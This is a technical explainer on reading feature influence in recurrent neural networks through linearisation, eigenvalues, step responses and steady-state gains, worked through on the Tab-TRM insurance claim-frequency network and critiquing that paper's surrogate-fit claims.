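# Linearising a trained recurrent network to read feature influence from eigenvalues, step responses and steady-state gains

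## How a linear recurrent system responds to its inputs

A recurrent neural network repeatedly updates a vector, called its latent state or hidden state, using the same function and weights at every step. Each update computes a new latent state from the old one and the network's inputs. After the last step, a readout, or decoder, turns the latent state into a prediction, such as a price or a class label. Some recurrent networks take a new input at every step, such as the next word of a film review being classified. Others hold a single set of inputs constant and refine the latent state for a fixed number of steps.

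People who use a recurrent network often want to know how much each input feature changes the prediction. This can't be read directly from the weights, because whatever a feature adds to the latent state at one step goes through the update again at the next and mixes with the rest of the state. If the update is linear, control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how systems react to signals, provides exact formulas for the effect of an input after any number of steps. Most trained networks are not linear, so analysts study a linear system in place of the network. Findings about the linear system may not hold for the network and need to be checked separately.

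### The linear state-space model

The standard form is

s(t+1) = A s(t) + B u + c, with output y(t) = C s(t).

Here s(t) is the latent state after t steps and u is the vector of inputs. The transition matrix A maps the latent state at one step to its contribution to the next state. Each column of the input matrix B is what one unit of the corresponding input adds directly to the latent state in a single step. The vector c is a constant offset, and C is a linear readout.

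Start from a state s(0), hold u constant, and apply the update T times:

s(T) = A^T s(0) + (I + A + A^2 + ... + A^(T-1)) (B u + c).

I is the identity matrix, and A^T means A raised to the power T, not the transpose. To find the effect of one feature, run the system with and without it, and subtract. The terms in s(0) and c appear in both runs, so they cancel. A linear system is easy to interpret because the effect of a feature does not depend on the starting state or the other features, and doubling the input doubles the effect. These properties are not guaranteed in a nonlinear network.

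The readout may be nonlinear even when the update is linear. The formulas then give an input's exact effect on the latent state, but finding its effect on the prediction requires either running the readout or linearising it around a chosen state.

### Eigenvalues and modes

A right eigenvector of the transition matrix A is a pattern r in the latent state that A only rescales. It satisfies A r = λ r, where the number λ is its eigenvalue. Such a pattern is called a mode of the system, and after k steps it has been multiplied by λ^k. A mode with eigenvalue 0.5 halves at every step, one with eigenvalue 1 stays the same, and one with eigenvalue 1.1 grows without limit. A negative eigenvalue flips the mode's sign at every step. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and describe a rotation that shrinks or grows as it turns. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues, and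 if it is below 1, every disturbance eventually dies out.

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) convert eigenvalues into time constants, which are easier to interpret. Setting λ^t equal to e^(-t/τ) gives τ = 1/|ln|λ||, the number of steps a decaying mode takes to fall to about 37% of its initial size. The time constant is 1.4 steps for an eigenvalue of 0.5, 4.5 for 0.8 and about 100 for 0.99, so small differences between eigenvalues near 1 change it greatly.

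A feature rarely pushes the latent state along exactly one mode. To find out how much of the push goes into each, one needs the left eigenvectors. Suppose A has a full set of independent right eigenvectors, and put them side by side as the columns of a matrix R. The rows of the inverse of R are the left eigenvectors, ℓ. If b is a feature's column of B, then k steps after the push its effect on the output is the sum, over all modes, of

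λ^k × (ℓ·b) × (C r).

The factor ℓ·b measures how strongly the feature drives the mode, λ^k how much of that effect remains after k steps, and C r how much weight the readout gives the mode. The eigenvalues alone therefore give no information about any particular feature. A very slow mode may not affect the prediction, because either no feature drives it or the readout gives it no weight.

Dou and Principe (2023), in *Dynamic Analysis and an Eigen Initializer for Recurrent Neural Networks*, use the same decomposition to describe a linear recurrent network as a bank of simple filters, one per mode. They assume the eigenvectors are orthogonal, in which case the left and right eigenvectors coincide (up to complex conjugation) and one set is enough. Only a special class of matrices has orthogonal eigenvectors, and nothing in ordinary training pushes a transition matrix into that class. The filter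 description still holds without this assumption, as long as the left eigenvectors supply the input weights.

### From a single push to a steady state

The impulse response is the system's output after a feature is switched on for a single step. Boyd's Stanford lecture notes, *Linear dynamical systems with inputs & outputs* (2012), give it at step t as C A^(t-1) B, where B maps the input into the state, A updates that state t-1 times, and C maps the result to the output.

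Now switch the feature on and leave it on. Every step adds a new push while the earlier ones are still working their way through, so the output is the running sum of the impulse response. This is the step response, and it is the relevant one for any network that holds its inputs constant. After T steps the effect of a constant unit input on the latent state is the finite-horizon gain,

(I + A + A^2 + ... + A^(T-1)) B.

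There is a shorter form. Multiply the sum in brackets by (I - A) and all the terms cancel in pairs except the first and the last, which leaves I - A^T. As long as no eigenvalue equals exactly 1, I - A has an inverse, and the finite-horizon gain becomes

(I - A^T)(I - A)^-1 B.

(A mode with eigenvalue exactly 1 is a pure accumulator. It adds the same amount every step, so its contribution is simply proportional to T.)

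The steady-state gain drops the A^T. One can also get it directly by asking which latent state the update would leave unchanged. With the offset set aside, such a state satisfies s = A s + B u, and solving for s gives

s = (I - A)^-1 B u.

Bao, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Transient Signal Propagation in Heterogeneous Networks under Various Inputs*, derive the continuous-time counterpart of the steady-state gain and point out that it equals the area under the impulse response. The steady-state gain therefore includes the full effect of a single impulse, even the part that would come long after the network has stopped.

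The two gains differ by A^T (I - A)^-1 B, and the steady-state gain is the limit of the finite-horizon gain only if this difference goes to zero. A spectral radius below 1 guarantees it, and stability in this sense is the condition Boyd attaches to the result. The mode formula shows a second way. In the output, each mode contributes

(C r)(ℓ·b)(1 - λ^T)/(1 - λ),

which settles if |λ| is below 1. A mode with |λ| of 1 or more does no harm if (C r)(ℓ·b) is zero, meaning that the feature does not drive it or the readout gives it no weight. A trained network has no particular reason to meet that condition exactly, and "almost zero" is not enough for a limit, since a growing mode overtakes everything else in the end. It may be quite enough for a run of six steps, though.

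A computer can invert I - A just as readily for an unstable system as for a stable one, so the calculation produces no error when the stability condition fails. Training can produce unstable linear systems. Dou and Principe trained a linear recurrent network to classify handwritten digits and found eigenvalues with absolute values up to 1.02, which they attributed to the fixed length of the training sequences. Starting from zero, a single mode with eigenvalue 1.02 and a constant input of one unit reaches 37 after 28 steps (one per row of pixels in their row-by-row version of the task) and is still rising. The steady-state formula gives 1/(1 - 1.02) = -50, which has the wrong sign. This value is still a fixed point, so a state that starts at exactly -50 stays there, but a state that starts anywhere else moves further and further away from it.

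Even in a stable system, the steady-state gain doesn't show how quickly each state responds to an input. In one of Boyd's examples, a single voltage drives an electrical circuit with four capacitors. The steady-state gain is 1 for all four, so by that measure the voltage affects them identically. Their step responses differ, with the first capacitor charging soonest and the fourth last, with delays of around 10 time units.

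### Two features that change places

A system with two latent numbers is enough to make a ranking of features come out backwards. Take

A = [[0.8, 0.5], [0, 0.5]],

written row by row, and let the output be the first latent number. Feature 1 enters as (0, 1), so it pushes only the second latent number, which then feeds the first through the 0.5 in the top right corner. Feature 2 enters as (0.9, 0) and pushes the first latent number directly. The eigenvalues are 0.8 and 0.5, so the system is comfortably stable.

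The inverse of I - A is [[5, 5], [0, 2]], and the steady-state gains of the output are 5 for feature 1 and 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for feature 2. Feature 1 looks more influential. The step responses look like this:

| Steps | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 1.15 | 2.20 |
| 6 | 2.87 | 3.32 |
| 9 | 3.89 | 3.90 |
| 10 | 4.11 | 4.02 |
| 20 | 4.90 | 4.45 |
| limit | 5 | 4.5 |

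In a network that stops after six steps, feature 2 has the larger effect by a clear margin. The ranking changes only at the tenth step.

The delay in feature 1's effect comes from the system's two modes. The slow mode (eigenvalue 0.8) has right eigenvector (1, 0) and left eigenvector (1, 5/3). The fast mode (eigenvalue 0.5) has right eigenvector (-5/3, 1) and left eigenvector (0, 1). Feature 1 drives the slow mode with strength 5/3, nearly twice the 0.9 of feature 2. But it also drives the fast mode, which contributes to the output with the opposite sign, so the total effect k steps after a push is (5/3)(0.8^k - 0.5^k). The two contributions cancel at k = 0, and the large effect of feature 1 appears only as the fast mode decays.

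Bao and colleagues show that gains multiply along a single chain of connections while response times add, so strength and speed are separate properties of a pathway. Their theory is for continuous time, but the same arithmetic works in discrete time. For feature 1, the second latent number multiplies a constant input by 1/(1 - 0.5) = 2, the connection multiplies it by 0.5, and the first latent number multiplies it by 1/(1 - 0.8) = 5, for a total gain of 5. The average delay is the mean of the lag k, weighted by the impulse response. It is 4 steps for feature 2. Feature 1 has the same 4 steps, plus 1 for the second latent number and 1 for the connection, for a total of 6. In a run of only six steps, much of feature 1's effect does not have time to arrive.

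When a network runs for a fixed number of steps, the finite-horizon gain describes its prediction. The steady-state gain describes a run long enough for the network to settle, and the steady-state ranking would have been correct if the network had run that long.

### Growth inside a stable system

The cancellation was possible because the two modes are not at right angles. A matrix with this property is non-normal. *Non-normal Dynamics on Non-reciprocal Networks* (2025) defines a non-normal matrix as one that does not commute with its transpose, and the eigenvectors of such a matrix are typically not orthogonal. The paper uses the angle between them as a rough gauge of the temporary effects, which are stronger when the angle is smaller. In the example above, the angle is about 31 degrees.

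Coupling can greatly amplify a disturbance before it decays, as well as delay the decay. If the coupling in the example is raised from 0.5 to 5, the eigenvalues stay at 0.8 and 0.5, because the eigenvalues of a triangular matrix are its diagonal entries. But a disturbance of (0, 1) now becomes (5, 0.5) after one step and (6.5, 0.25) after two, then decays. Saiprasad, Troude and Sornette (2026), in *Inferring Non-Normal Amplification Geometry from Multivariate Time Series*, work through the continuous-time version, with decay rates of 1 and 2 and a coupling α. The response peaks at α/4, so increasing α can make the peak arbitrarily large without changing either eigenvalue. They attribute the long-run decay rate to the eigenvalues and the path before then to the geometry of the eigenvectors.

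The largest singular value of A is the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector in one step. It equals the spectral radius if A is normal but can be much larger if A is non-normal, in which case a disturbance can stay enlarged for many steps. *Non-normal spectral signatures of instability in neural network training dynamics* (2026) gives an example from a momentum optimiser (a procedure for training networks), not a recurrent network. The optimiser's transition matrix has a spectral radius of 0.949, but the greatest possible amplification peaks at about 5.1 after one step and stays above 1 for roughly 30 steps. In a recurrent network with that transition matrix, some disturbances would still be larger at the end of a six-step run than when they started, and the spectral radius would not show this.

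Trained networks do behave like this. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (2026) examines recurrent networks that solve puzzles such as Sudoku by repeated refinement. In the successful ones, the largest singular value is about 4 to 5.4 times the spectral radius, but random disturbances never grew. The update amplifies only a few directions, and a random vector lies mostly outside them. A test with random noise may therefore find nothing unusual in a network that amplifies one feature fivefold because that feature's column of B lies in an amplified direction. Strong non-normality also does not imply that a network works well. In the same paper, an older design, the Neural GPU, had a ratio of 17.7, drifted instead of settling, and solved none of the puzzles.

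*Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) describes a more extreme case, an image classifier of a type called the Continuous Thought Machine. Its linearised update has a spectral radius of about 0.15, which gives a time constant of roughly half a step. The state can still grow over a single step, and it lags behind the point it is moving towards, even though the eigenvalues alone suggest that any disturbance should vanish almost at once. The paper attributes this to a nearly pure feed-forward structure within the recurrent update, in which patterns pass activity along a chain and feed little of it back to themselves.

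That finding relies on the Schur form, which rewrites A in orthogonal coordinates, with the eigenvalues on the diagonal and the couplings between patterns above it. (The two-feature example is already in Schur form.) *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space* (2026) recommends the Schur form over eigenvectors for strongly non-normal networks. When eigenvectors are nearly parallel, the weights ℓ·b and C r can be very large and cancel each other, and a small change in A, such as a second training run might produce, can change them drastically. Computing the step response by applying A repeatedly avoids this problem. It is probably wise to trust the sum over all modes more than an interpretation of any single mode.

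### Three ways to get a linear system from a network

All of this assumes that we have A and B. There are three common ways to obtain them for a trained network, and the resulting A and B describe something different in each case.

One option is to train a network whose update is already linear. *Tab-TRM* (Padayachy, Richman and Wüthrich, 2026) does this with an insurance pricing network, removing the nonlinear functions from the update before training but keeping the readout nonlinear. If the update contains no other nonlinear operation, one can calculate A, B and c from the weights by algebra, and the linear system describes everything before the readout exactly. However, the findings apply only to this network, and a nonlinear network trained on the same data may have found a different solution.

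**Take Jacobians at an operating point.** A Jacobian is the matrix of first derivatives of a function at a chosen point. Write the update as h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t)), pick a state h* and an input x*, and expand to first order:

F(h* + Δh, x* + Δx) ≈ F(h*, x*) + J_rec Δh + J_inp Δx.

The Jacobian with respect to the state, J_rec, corresponds to A, and the Jacobian with respect to the input, J_inp, corresponds to B. The software package rnntoolkit linearises the network at any state and input the user supplies, and also returns the eigenvalues. h* is usually a fixed point, a state that the update leaves unchanged for the given input. According to *Embodied sensorimotor control* (2025), a review of network models of movement, researchers typically reverse-engineer a recurrent network by linearising it around fixed points. Maheswaranathan and colleagues find these points numerically, starting from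 states that the network visits and minimising the squared distance between h and F(h, 0).

The linearised system describes small departures from one point. At a stable fixed point, the steady-state gain (I - J_rec)^-1 J_inp is exactly the derivative of the nonlinear network's fixed point with respect to the input. Away from a fixed point, the state changes at each step, and the Jacobian changes with it. The exact sensitivity of the final state then involves a product of different Jacobians, one per step, which powers of a single Jacobian only approximate.

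In the same sentiment study, a single linearisation run over a whole document in place of the network classified much worse than the original. A linear model that the researchers trained directly was only around 3% worse. Linear models were therefore nearly good enough for the task, and the larger drop came from approximating a nonlinear network with a linear model.

To fit a linear surrogate, one runs the network, records its latent states and inputs, and uses least squares to find the matrices A and B that best predict each next state. *Dynamic mode decomposition with control* (Proctor, Brunton and Kutz, 2014) sets out this method for systems whose equations are unknown. It stacks the states and inputs into one matrix, so that a single regression yields both A and B. The method is now routinely used on recurrent networks too. For example, *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State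 Networks using InputDSA* (2026) applies it to networks in reinforcement learning, where the inputs are the current observation and the previous action and reward.

A surrogate describes the average behaviour of the update over the recorded states, which can be very far from the local behaviour even when the fit is perfect. For example, a network with a single latent number, no input, and the update h(t+1) = tanh(2 h(t)) has stable fixed points at about 0.96 and -0.96 and an unstable one at 0. The Jacobian is 2 at zero and about 0.17 at either stable point, so a small disturbance near a stable point shrinks by about five sixths at each step. If many runs are recorded after they have settled, some at the upper point and some at the lower, every recorded state maps to itself, and the least-squares slope is exactly 1, with no error. Reading that slope as an eigenvalue would wrongly suggest that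 small disturbances last forever, because the slope describes the differences between runs and contains no information about how a disturbance changes within a run.

The fit also depends on what is recorded. Proctor and colleagues warn that if the inputs are left out, their effects are attributed to the internal dynamics. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2025) warn in *InputDSA* that unrecorded latent numbers bias the estimate of B, because inputs also act through them with a delay. They simulated nonlinear systems with 20 latent numbers, observed only 2 of them, and checked whether the estimates of B grouped the systems correctly. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the ordinary fit scored 0.19 and a corrected method 0.83. In an artificial network everything can be recorded, but it is easy to forget a part. An LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, carries two vectors from step to step.

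When a network holds its inputs constant and the recording contains only settled states, regression cannot separate the effects of A and B, even if the update is exactly linear. Each settled state is a fixed function of the inputs, so many pairs of A and B fit equally well. Any of these pairs for which I - A has an inverse gives the correct steady-state gain, because the data contain that relation. But the eigenvalues and step response depend on which pair the software picks. Determining them requires a recording that includes the early steps, while the latent state is still changing.

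## Recovering the transition matrix of an insurance pricing network

Tab-TRM (Tabular Tiny Recursive Model), which Padayachy and colleagues published in January 2026, predicts how often a motor insurance policy will lead to a claim. It adapts the Tiny Recursive Model, a small network that solves puzzles such as Sudoku by repeatedly applying the same weights to a draft answer. Padayachy and colleagues derive a transition matrix algebraically for a linear version of Tab-TRM and fit linear surrogates to the nonlinear version, so the two approaches can be compared on one task.

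### The data and the network

The data are French motor third-party liability policies, a common benchmark in actuarial research. *The Credibility Transformer* (2024), which describes an earlier pricing network, uses 610,206 of these policies for training and 67,801 for testing. The training policies have about 7.35 claims per 100 years of cover.

Each policy has nine features. *In-Context Learning Enhanced Credibility Transformer* (2025) lists four categorical features (area, region, vehicle brand and fuel) and five numerical ones (vehicle power, vehicle age, driver age, population density and bonus-malus). According to *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (2026), bonus-malus is a score between 50 and 230 that rises with every accident the driver is liable for.

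Tab-TRM turns each feature into a token, a learned vector of 28 numbers. For a categorical feature, it looks up the vector for that category. For a numerical feature, the encoder first squashes extreme values so that everything lies between -3 and 3. It then represents the result as 11 numbers, each a piecewise-linear function with learned boundaries. Finally, it multiplies these numbers by a matrix and applies a nonlinear function, GELU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and sends large negative ones to almost zero. The encoders can therefore learn a curved relationship between driver age and risk before the recurrent part of the network begins.

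The latent state has two parts, also of 28 numbers each, which Padayachy and colleagues call the answer a and the reasoning state z. Both start from learned values that are the same for every policy. In each of six outer steps, the network updates z three times, using a, z and all nine tokens, and then updates a once, using only a and z. This makes 18 updates of z and six of a. Every update adds a correction to the old value. In an automated search over designs, the simplest correction worked best, which was one matrix multiplication plus an offset, followed by GELU.

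After the sixth outer step, a decoder with two hidden layers takes a, but not z, as input and outputs the natural log of the predicted claim frequency per year. Multiplying this frequency by the policy's exposure, the fraction of the year it was active, gives the expected number of claims.

### Time as refinement

The network receives each policy once, and the step number t counts how many times it has refined its answer, not calendar time. The nine tokens are constant inputs, so a feature's effect is its step response after six steps.

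The outer step is the natural unit of time because the network performs the same operations in each one. If t counted updates of z instead, every third update would follow a different rule because it also changes a, and no single transition matrix could describe all the updates.

### From the update rules to A, B and c

To get a linear recursion, Padayachy and colleagues remove GELU from the corrections, which leaves only matrices and offsets. They also simplify the notation by replacing the nine tokens with their mean, ē. The update of z is then

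z ← z + W_zz z + W_az a + W_f ē + b_z.

Subscript letters run from source to destination, so W_az carries a into z, and W_za carries z into a. W_f carries the features into z, and b_z is an offset.

The answer a and the mean token ē do not change during the three inner updates. Everything except z can therefore go into one constant vector, g = W_az a + W_f ē + b_z. With A_z = I + W_zz, the rule becomes

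z ← A_z z + g.

One update gives A_z z + g. A second gives A_z^2 z + (I + A_z) g. After m updates the result is A_z^m z + S g, where

S = I + A_z + ... + A_z^(m-1).

In Tab-TRM m is 3, so S = I + A_z + A_z^2. The inner loop is itself a small linear system with a constant input, and S is the sum that appears in its finite-horizon gain. Writing g out in full gives the reasoning state at the end of the outer step:

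z(t+1) = A_z^m z(t) + S W_az a(t) + S W_f ē + S b_z.

The answer then changes once, using the new z:

a(t+1) = (I + W_aa) a(t) + W_za z(t+1) + b_a.

Substituting the expression for z(t+1) leaves only quantities from the previous step on the right:

a(t+1) = (I + W_aa + W_za S W_az) a(t) + W_za A_z^m z(t) + W_za S W_f ē + b_a + W_za S b_z.

Stacking a on top of z gives a state s of 56 numbers and the standard form s(t+1) = A s(t) + B ē + c, with

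A = [[I + W_aa + W_za S W_az, W_za A_z^m], [S W_az, A_z^m]],

B = [[W_za S W_f], [S W_f]],

c = [[b_a + W_za S b_z], [S b_z]].

A is 56 × 56 and B is 56 × 28. The old answer affects the new one in three ways, all contained in the top left block of A. It is carried forward (I), it contributes a direct correction (W_aa), and it acts through the reasoning state (W_za S W_az). The top block of B shows that features affect the answer within the first outer step, even though the update of a does not take them as input.

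A version in which a and z are single numbers makes the formulas easy to check. Let W_zz = -0.5, W_az = 0.2, W_f = 1, W_aa = -0.2 and W_za = 0.4, with no offsets. Then A_z = 0.5, S = 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75, and A_z^3 = 0.125, which gives

A = [[0.94, 0.05], [0.35, 0.125]] and B = [[0.7], [1.75]].

If the state starts at zero and the input stays at 1, the original rules take z to 1, 1.5 and then 1.75, and a to 0.4 × 1.75 = 0.7, which matches B. Another outer step of the original rules takes a to 1.4455, and the matrices give the same value, 0.94 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 1.75 + 0.7 = 1.4455.

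Since every policy starts from the same a and z, two policies' latent states after six steps differ by exactly

(I + A + A^2 + ... + A^5) B (ē_1 - ē_2),

where ē_1 and ē_2 are their mean tokens. The finite-horizon gain accounts for everything that distinguishes one policy from another before the decoder. This is exact only if the recursion contains no layer normalisation, an operation that rescales a vector according to its own spread.

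### Why each feature needs its own input weights

Using the mean token ē keeps the formulas short but hides the quantity needed to compare features. All nine tokens in ē go through the same matrix W_f, so B contains no information about individual features. Each of B's 28 columns corresponds to one coordinate of the embedding, and features such as driver age and fuel type share these coordinates.

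Padayachy and colleagues note that their implementation doesn't average the tokens. It joins them into one long vector and gives each position its own block of weights, which is equivalent to the mean-token form only if all the blocks are equal. To describe the network as implemented, one replaces W_f ē with

W_1 e_1 + W_2 e_2 + ... + W_9 e_9,

where e_j is the token of feature j and W_j its block of weights. The rest of the derivation goes through unchanged. A stays the same, and B becomes nine blocks side by side, one for each feature, with W_za S W_j on top and S W_j below. It now has 252 columns.

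If a network has a separate weight block for each token, averaging the blocks can give badly wrong results. For example, if two tokens were single numbers with weights 1 and -1, the average weight would be zero, and both features would seem to have no effect. In a network that shares its weights across tokens, features can still have different effects, but only because their tokens differ.

Each column of a feature's own block gives the effect of a one-unit change in one embedding coordinate, not of a change in the feature itself, such as a driver's age. To find the effect of a driver being 50 instead of 30, one would encode both ages, subtract the token for 30 from the token for 50, and multiply the difference by the finite-horizon gain of the driver-age block. The result is exact for the latent state, but another 20 years from age 50 may have a different effect because the encoder is nonlinear.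 The effect on the predicted claim frequency also depends on the policy's other features, which the decoder combines with age.

### A retrained network

Padayachy and colleagues trained the linear variant separately, with encoders and a decoder of the same design, rather than putting Tab-TRM's trained weights into these formulas. The matrix A, the spectral radius of 1.44 and the feature influences they publish therefore belong to a second network.

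The two networks can be expected to work differently because GELU never outputs less than about -0.17. In the original Tab-TRM, a coordinate of the answer can therefore fall by at most about 0.17 in one outer step and about 1.02 over the whole run, but it can rise without limit. The linear variant can make equally large corrections in both directions, so training can find solutions for it that the original network could not carry out.

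To compare the networks' accuracy, Padayachy and colleagues use the Poisson deviance, a standard measure of error for counts. If μ_i is the expected number of claims on policy i and y_i the observed number, the deviance averages

2 [μ_i - y_i - y_i log(μ_i / y_i)]

over all n test policies, with the last term set to zero when there are no claims. Lower values are better. The table gives test deviances in units of 10^-2. The ensembles average the predictions of several separately trained networks, ten in the case of the full Tab-TRM and the linear variant.

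| Model | Average single network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| No features | 25.445 | |
| Generalised linear model | 24.102 | |
| Linear variant, 28 dimensions | 23.742 | 23.698 |
| Tab-TRM, 4 dimensions | 23.706 | 23.651 |
| Tab-TRM, 28 dimensions | 23.666 | 23.589 |

The generalised linear model, the traditional pricing method, adds up one contribution per feature and takes the exponential of the sum. It achieves about 72% of the full ensemble's improvement over a model with no features, and the linear variant achieves about 94%. Padayachy and colleagues report that the linear variant is within 0.1 of the full model. This is true of the average single networks, which differ by 0.076, but not of the ensembles, which differ by 0.109.

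*Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) explains how to interpret such gaps. A fall of Δ in the mean deviance raises the average log-likelihood by Δ/2 per policy. The gap of 0.109 × 10^-2 between the ensembles is therefore a log-likelihood difference of about 0.0005 per policy, or 37 over the whole test set. Although small per policy, the loss from removing GELU is about a fifth of the gap between the generalised linear model and the full ensemble, which totals 174.

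It's less clear that the recursion deserves the credit for the linear variant's accuracy. Padayachy and colleagues take the result as evidence that composing functions in latent space is a powerful mechanism for tabular data. But composing linear functions only gives another linear function. Without layer normalisation, the linear variant's six outer steps collapse into

a(6) = G_1 e_1 + G_2 e_2 + ... + G_9 e_9 + constant,

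where each G_j is a fixed matrix. A network with the same encoders and decoder and a single matrix between them could make identical predictions. The recursion may still help training find good weights, but it does not let the linear variant represent anything new.

In the same equation, each feature contributes its own vector to the answer regardless of the others. The linear variant can therefore represent interactions, such as a powerful car being riskier with a young driver, only through the decoder. A generalised additive model, which adds up one smooth curve per feature and has no decoder to mix them, scores 23.956 in the same comparison. The linear variant's lead over it probably comes mostly from the decoder.

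The nonlinear Tab-TRM with four-dimensional embeddings predicts better than the linear version with 28-dimensional ones, both on average and as an ensemble. Padayachy and colleagues argue that nonlinearity in the recursion is unimportant on these data because 28-dimensional embeddings already capture the complexity. Nonlinear updates do seem to make up for a much smaller embedding, as this argument suggests, but they still improve the predictions at 28 dimensions. A linear variant with four dimensions, which the paper does not report, would test the argument more directly. If the argument is right, that variant should do much worse than its nonlinear counterpart.

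### How linear is the original network?

The evidence about the original, nonlinear Tab-TRM comes from linear surrogates. Padayachy and colleagues ran the trained network on 512 random test policies and recorded a and z after each outer step. They then used least squares to predict the changes in a and z from their current values and the nine tokens. Predicting the change is a harder test than predicting the next state, because the next state is partly a copy of the current one.

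Padayachy and colleagues measure the quality of the fits with R², the share of the variation that a fit accounts for. They report it as above 0.9 in one passage and above 0.8 across the steps in another. The two figures may refer to different fits, since the paper plots both an overall R² and one for each step, but they don't explain the difference. When they repeated the analysis on the four-dimensional network, R² fell to about 0.8 for changes in a and 0.5 for changes in z. They conclude that the recursion is close to linear when the embeddings are large and more nonlinear when they are small.

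The paper describes no separate policies for scoring the surrogates, so the R² values appear to be in-sample. The 512 policies come from the test set, so the network did not train on them, but the surrogates were fitted to them. This matters because least squares will fit even pure noise if it has enough regressors, the quantities from which it predicts. With p independent regressors and n cases, the expected R² on noise is p/(n - 1).

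Each surrogate has 11 vectors of 28 numbers, or 308 regressors, for 512 cases. If all the regressors were independent, they would explain about 60% of the variation in pure noise, but some are not. According to *The Credibility Transformer*, the four categorical features have 6, 2, 11 and 22 categories. Since each surrogate also includes a constant, their tokens can supply at most 5, 1, 10 and 21 independent regressors, which is 37 in total instead of 112. The numerical features supply at most 140 and the latent state at most 56, which brings the maximum to 233. With 233 independent regressors, the expected R² on noise is still 0.46.

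With four dimensions there are only 44 regressors, at most 41 of them independent, and the expected R² on noise is 0.08. Changing the embedding size therefore changes both the network and the surrogates' capacity to overfit, so some of the fall in R² would have happened even if both networks were equally nonlinear.

The usual correction for the number of regressors replaces R² with 1 - (1 - R²)(n - 1)/(n - p - 1). Applying it to the reported values gives the following.

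| Embedding | Reported R² | Expected on noise | Corrected R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 dimensions, higher figure | 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| 28 dimensions, lower figure | 0.8 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| 4 dimensions, change in a | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.78 |
| 4 dimensions, change in z | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.46 |

These corrections are rough. They treat the residuals of the linear fit as noise, although in a deterministic network they are the nonlinear part of the update. They also use the maximum number of independent regressors and take "above 0.9" as 0.9. Still, they make the contrast between the two networks much weaker. There may be no real difference for changes in a, though the four-dimensional network still looks less linear for changes in z. A linear map probably accounts for most of the variation in the 28-dimensional network's updates, but the paper's phrase "remarkably well approximated" is too strong for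 in-sample fits of this size.

The corrected R² estimates how well the best possible linear map would do. The map that least squares fits to 512 policies does worse because its coefficients contain estimation error. If the regressors are roughly normally distributed, a reported R² of 0.9 corresponds to about 0.66 on new policies, and 0.8 to about 0.32. The same coefficient errors affect any eigenvalues computed from the fitted map.

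Padayachy and colleagues define a separate matrix A_t for each step. These matrices could all fit perfectly and still be quite different from one another, so a high R² on new policies would not establish that the network has a single transition matrix. Powers of A, and the gains that depend on them, make sense only if the same A applies throughout the run. A and B may also be hard to separate using the recorded states, because token sizes and predictions change little after the first few steps, and settled states do not determine the two matrices separately.

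The most direct test would be to use one surrogate in place of the original update at all six steps, pass the result to the trained decoder, and compute the deviance. The linear variant's deviance of 23.698 is not a substitute for this test, because a linear model trained from scratch can do much better than a linear replacement for a trained network, as it did in the sentiment study by Maheswaranathan and colleagues. There is enough data for the test. If the surrogate were fitted on 60,000 of the 67,801 test policies, 233 regressors would account for only about 0.4% of the variation in pure noise, and 7,801 policies would remain for scoring.

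## What the insurance network's eigenvalues, step responses and gains show

Padayachy and colleagues publish the eigenvalues of the transition matrix for the linear variant of Tab-TRM, along with each feature's step response and steady-state influence. They use these to explain how the network arrives at a price and which features raise or lower it. All three come from the same matrices A and B, and they are exact only if the variant contains no layer normalisation.

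### A spectral radius of 1.44

The spectral radius of A is 1.44. Padayachy and colleagues conclude that the recursion "acts as a finite-step refinement" and does not converge to a fixed point. The claim about convergence holds for the linear variant unless nothing excites the growing mode. A disturbance along that mode grows by 44% in each outer step, or by a factor of 1.44^6 = 8.9 over the six-step run. Ten steps would multiply it by 38.

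"Refinement" is harder to justify, because the word suggests corrections that get smaller. The inputs are constant, so subtracting one update from the next gives

s(t+1) - s(t) = A (s(t) - s(t-1)).

Each correction is the previous one multiplied by A, so along the growing mode the sixth correction is 1.44^5 = 6.2 times as large as the first. The corrections could still shrink overall if very little of the state lies along this mode, but the spectral radius doesn't show whether this is the case.

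It's also unclear whether training produced the growth. The eigenvalues of A_z = I + W_zz are 1 plus those of W_zz. Padayachy and colleagues built the network in Keras, a deep-learning library whose default rule would give the entries of W_zz random starting values with a standard deviation of about 0.077. A random 28 × 28 matrix with such entries has eigenvalues within roughly 0.41 of zero, so A_z would start with eigenvalues of up to about 1.41. Three inner updates would cube these, giving values of up to about 2.8 before any training.

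This estimate is rough because it ignores the connections through the answer, and the actual starting weights may have followed another rule. But it suggests that a spectral radius above 1 is normal for this design before any training, and that 1.44 could be left over from the starting weights. Measuring the spectral radius of an untrained copy would show whether training raised or lowered it. The values for all ten linear variants in the ensemble would also help, since the paper reports only one.

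### The nonlinear network levels off

The original Tab-TRM behaves differently from the network with the eigenvalue of 1.44. Padayachy and colleagues tracked the original's latent state and predictions for 512 test policies and found that both level off within a few outer steps. They describe the early steps as moving the prediction into the right region and the later ones as making smaller corrections, so "refinement" is a fair description of this network.

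GELU is a plausible reason for the difference. The nonlinear network can stop changing a coordinate by making the input to GELU strongly negative, because the output is then close to zero and stays there when the rest of the state changes slightly. A linear correction is zero only when its terms cancel exactly. If the state is slightly off that balance along a growing mode, the next correction moves it further away.

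Levelling off over six steps does not prove that the nonlinear network has a stable fixed point. The published curves for the state show the average lengths of a and z, and a vector can keep turning while its length stays the same. Running the network for longer is a better test. Padayachy and colleagues did this without retraining, varying the number of outer steps from 1 to 10 and the number of inner steps from 0 to 8, and computed the deviance on a random tenth of the training policies. The deviance was lowest, at 23.890 × 10^-2, with six outer and three inner steps, the setting used in training.

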